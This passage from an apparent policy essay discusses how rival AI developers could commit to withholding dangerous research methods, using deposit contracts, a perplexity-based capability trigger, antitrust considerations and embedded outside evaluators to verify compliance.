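A contract with one developer does not stop a rival from publishing the same method. In the two-firm model, each firm gained 3 by publishing if it expected the other to publish, whether its lead was worth 2 or 8. If both firms had signed a contract that penalized publishing by slightly more than 3, each would withhold the method regardless of what it expected the other to do.

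AI developers would need an outside penalty because they have no good way to punish each other for breaking a promise to restrict publication. In many agreements, each side can punish cheating by cheating in return, but a developer that responded to one dangerous paper by publishing another would only add to the harm.

Breaches of a limit on publication are easier to detect but harder to reverse than breaches of most other limits developers might agree to. If a company secretly trains a model above an agreed size, its rivals may not find out for months, but the company can still switch the model off. If it publishes a dangerous method, its rivals will know within the hour, but the company can't take the method back. An agreement on publication therefore needs a strong deterrent and a delay before anything goes out, while an agreement on capabilities needs good inspection.

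On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed an agreement of the first type. Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would move over time, and a developer could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

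Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The measure is appealing because it is a single number that developers already calculate, and a good score is hard to fake.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A developer could keep a model's perplexity above the limit while making it much better at finding software flaws.

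Kaplan's objection applies even more strongly to a promise about publication. A fairly weak text predictor could still find a dangerous result if its developer had trained it heavily to do so. A limit on capabilities also doesn't stop a developer from publishing how it built a model that stays within the limit. The exchange is still encouraging, because two competitors argued in public about how to measure a trigger, and one disclosed its numbers to make its case.

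### Whether competitors may agree to hold back

Competition law could prevent AI developers from agreeing with each other to restrict publication. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI developers make a similar argument about racing each other.

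European regulators have also punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required.

Under antitrust law, an agreement to withhold dangerous papers looks safer than an agreement to cap the quality of products, because developers don't sell the papers and each is already free to keep its own secrets. Competitors also often set safety standards together without breaking the law. The agreement would look much worse if the leading companies used it to keep harmless methods from smaller rivals. It should therefore cover only work that an independent body has judged dangerous, and let each company decide for itself about everything else.

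Governments can reduce the antitrust risk of agreements between companies. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. In the cryptography case, both companies dealt with the government, which probably also made coordination easier for their lawyers.

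### Evaluators inside the laboratory

All of these devices require someone other than the developer to establish that it has reached the trigger.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR much the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

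An embedded evaluator could check whether a trigger had been met without revealing how a model works. It would test the developer's best internal systems and announce only whether they had reached the agreed level. Rivals would learn little from that answer, and METR has already published much more about Anthropic.

METR has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could reassure each company that the other is keeping its side of an agreement. A shared evaluator would spare them from showing each other their research, which neither wants to do, and from exchanging sensitive information directly, which competition authorities dislike.

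There is some evidence that these evaluators will contradict the company that lets them in. METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal right of access that a bank examiner has. Anthropic could narrow that access or let the arrangement lapse as the trigger approached. A company might also try to redact the announcement, as Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence.

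A deposit contract could deal with both problems by treating either the evaluator's finding or the loss of the evaluator's access as proof that the developer has reached the trigger. The developer would then have at most a small chance of winning a dispute over whether it had reached the trigger, so the deposit could fall from 6 back towards 3.
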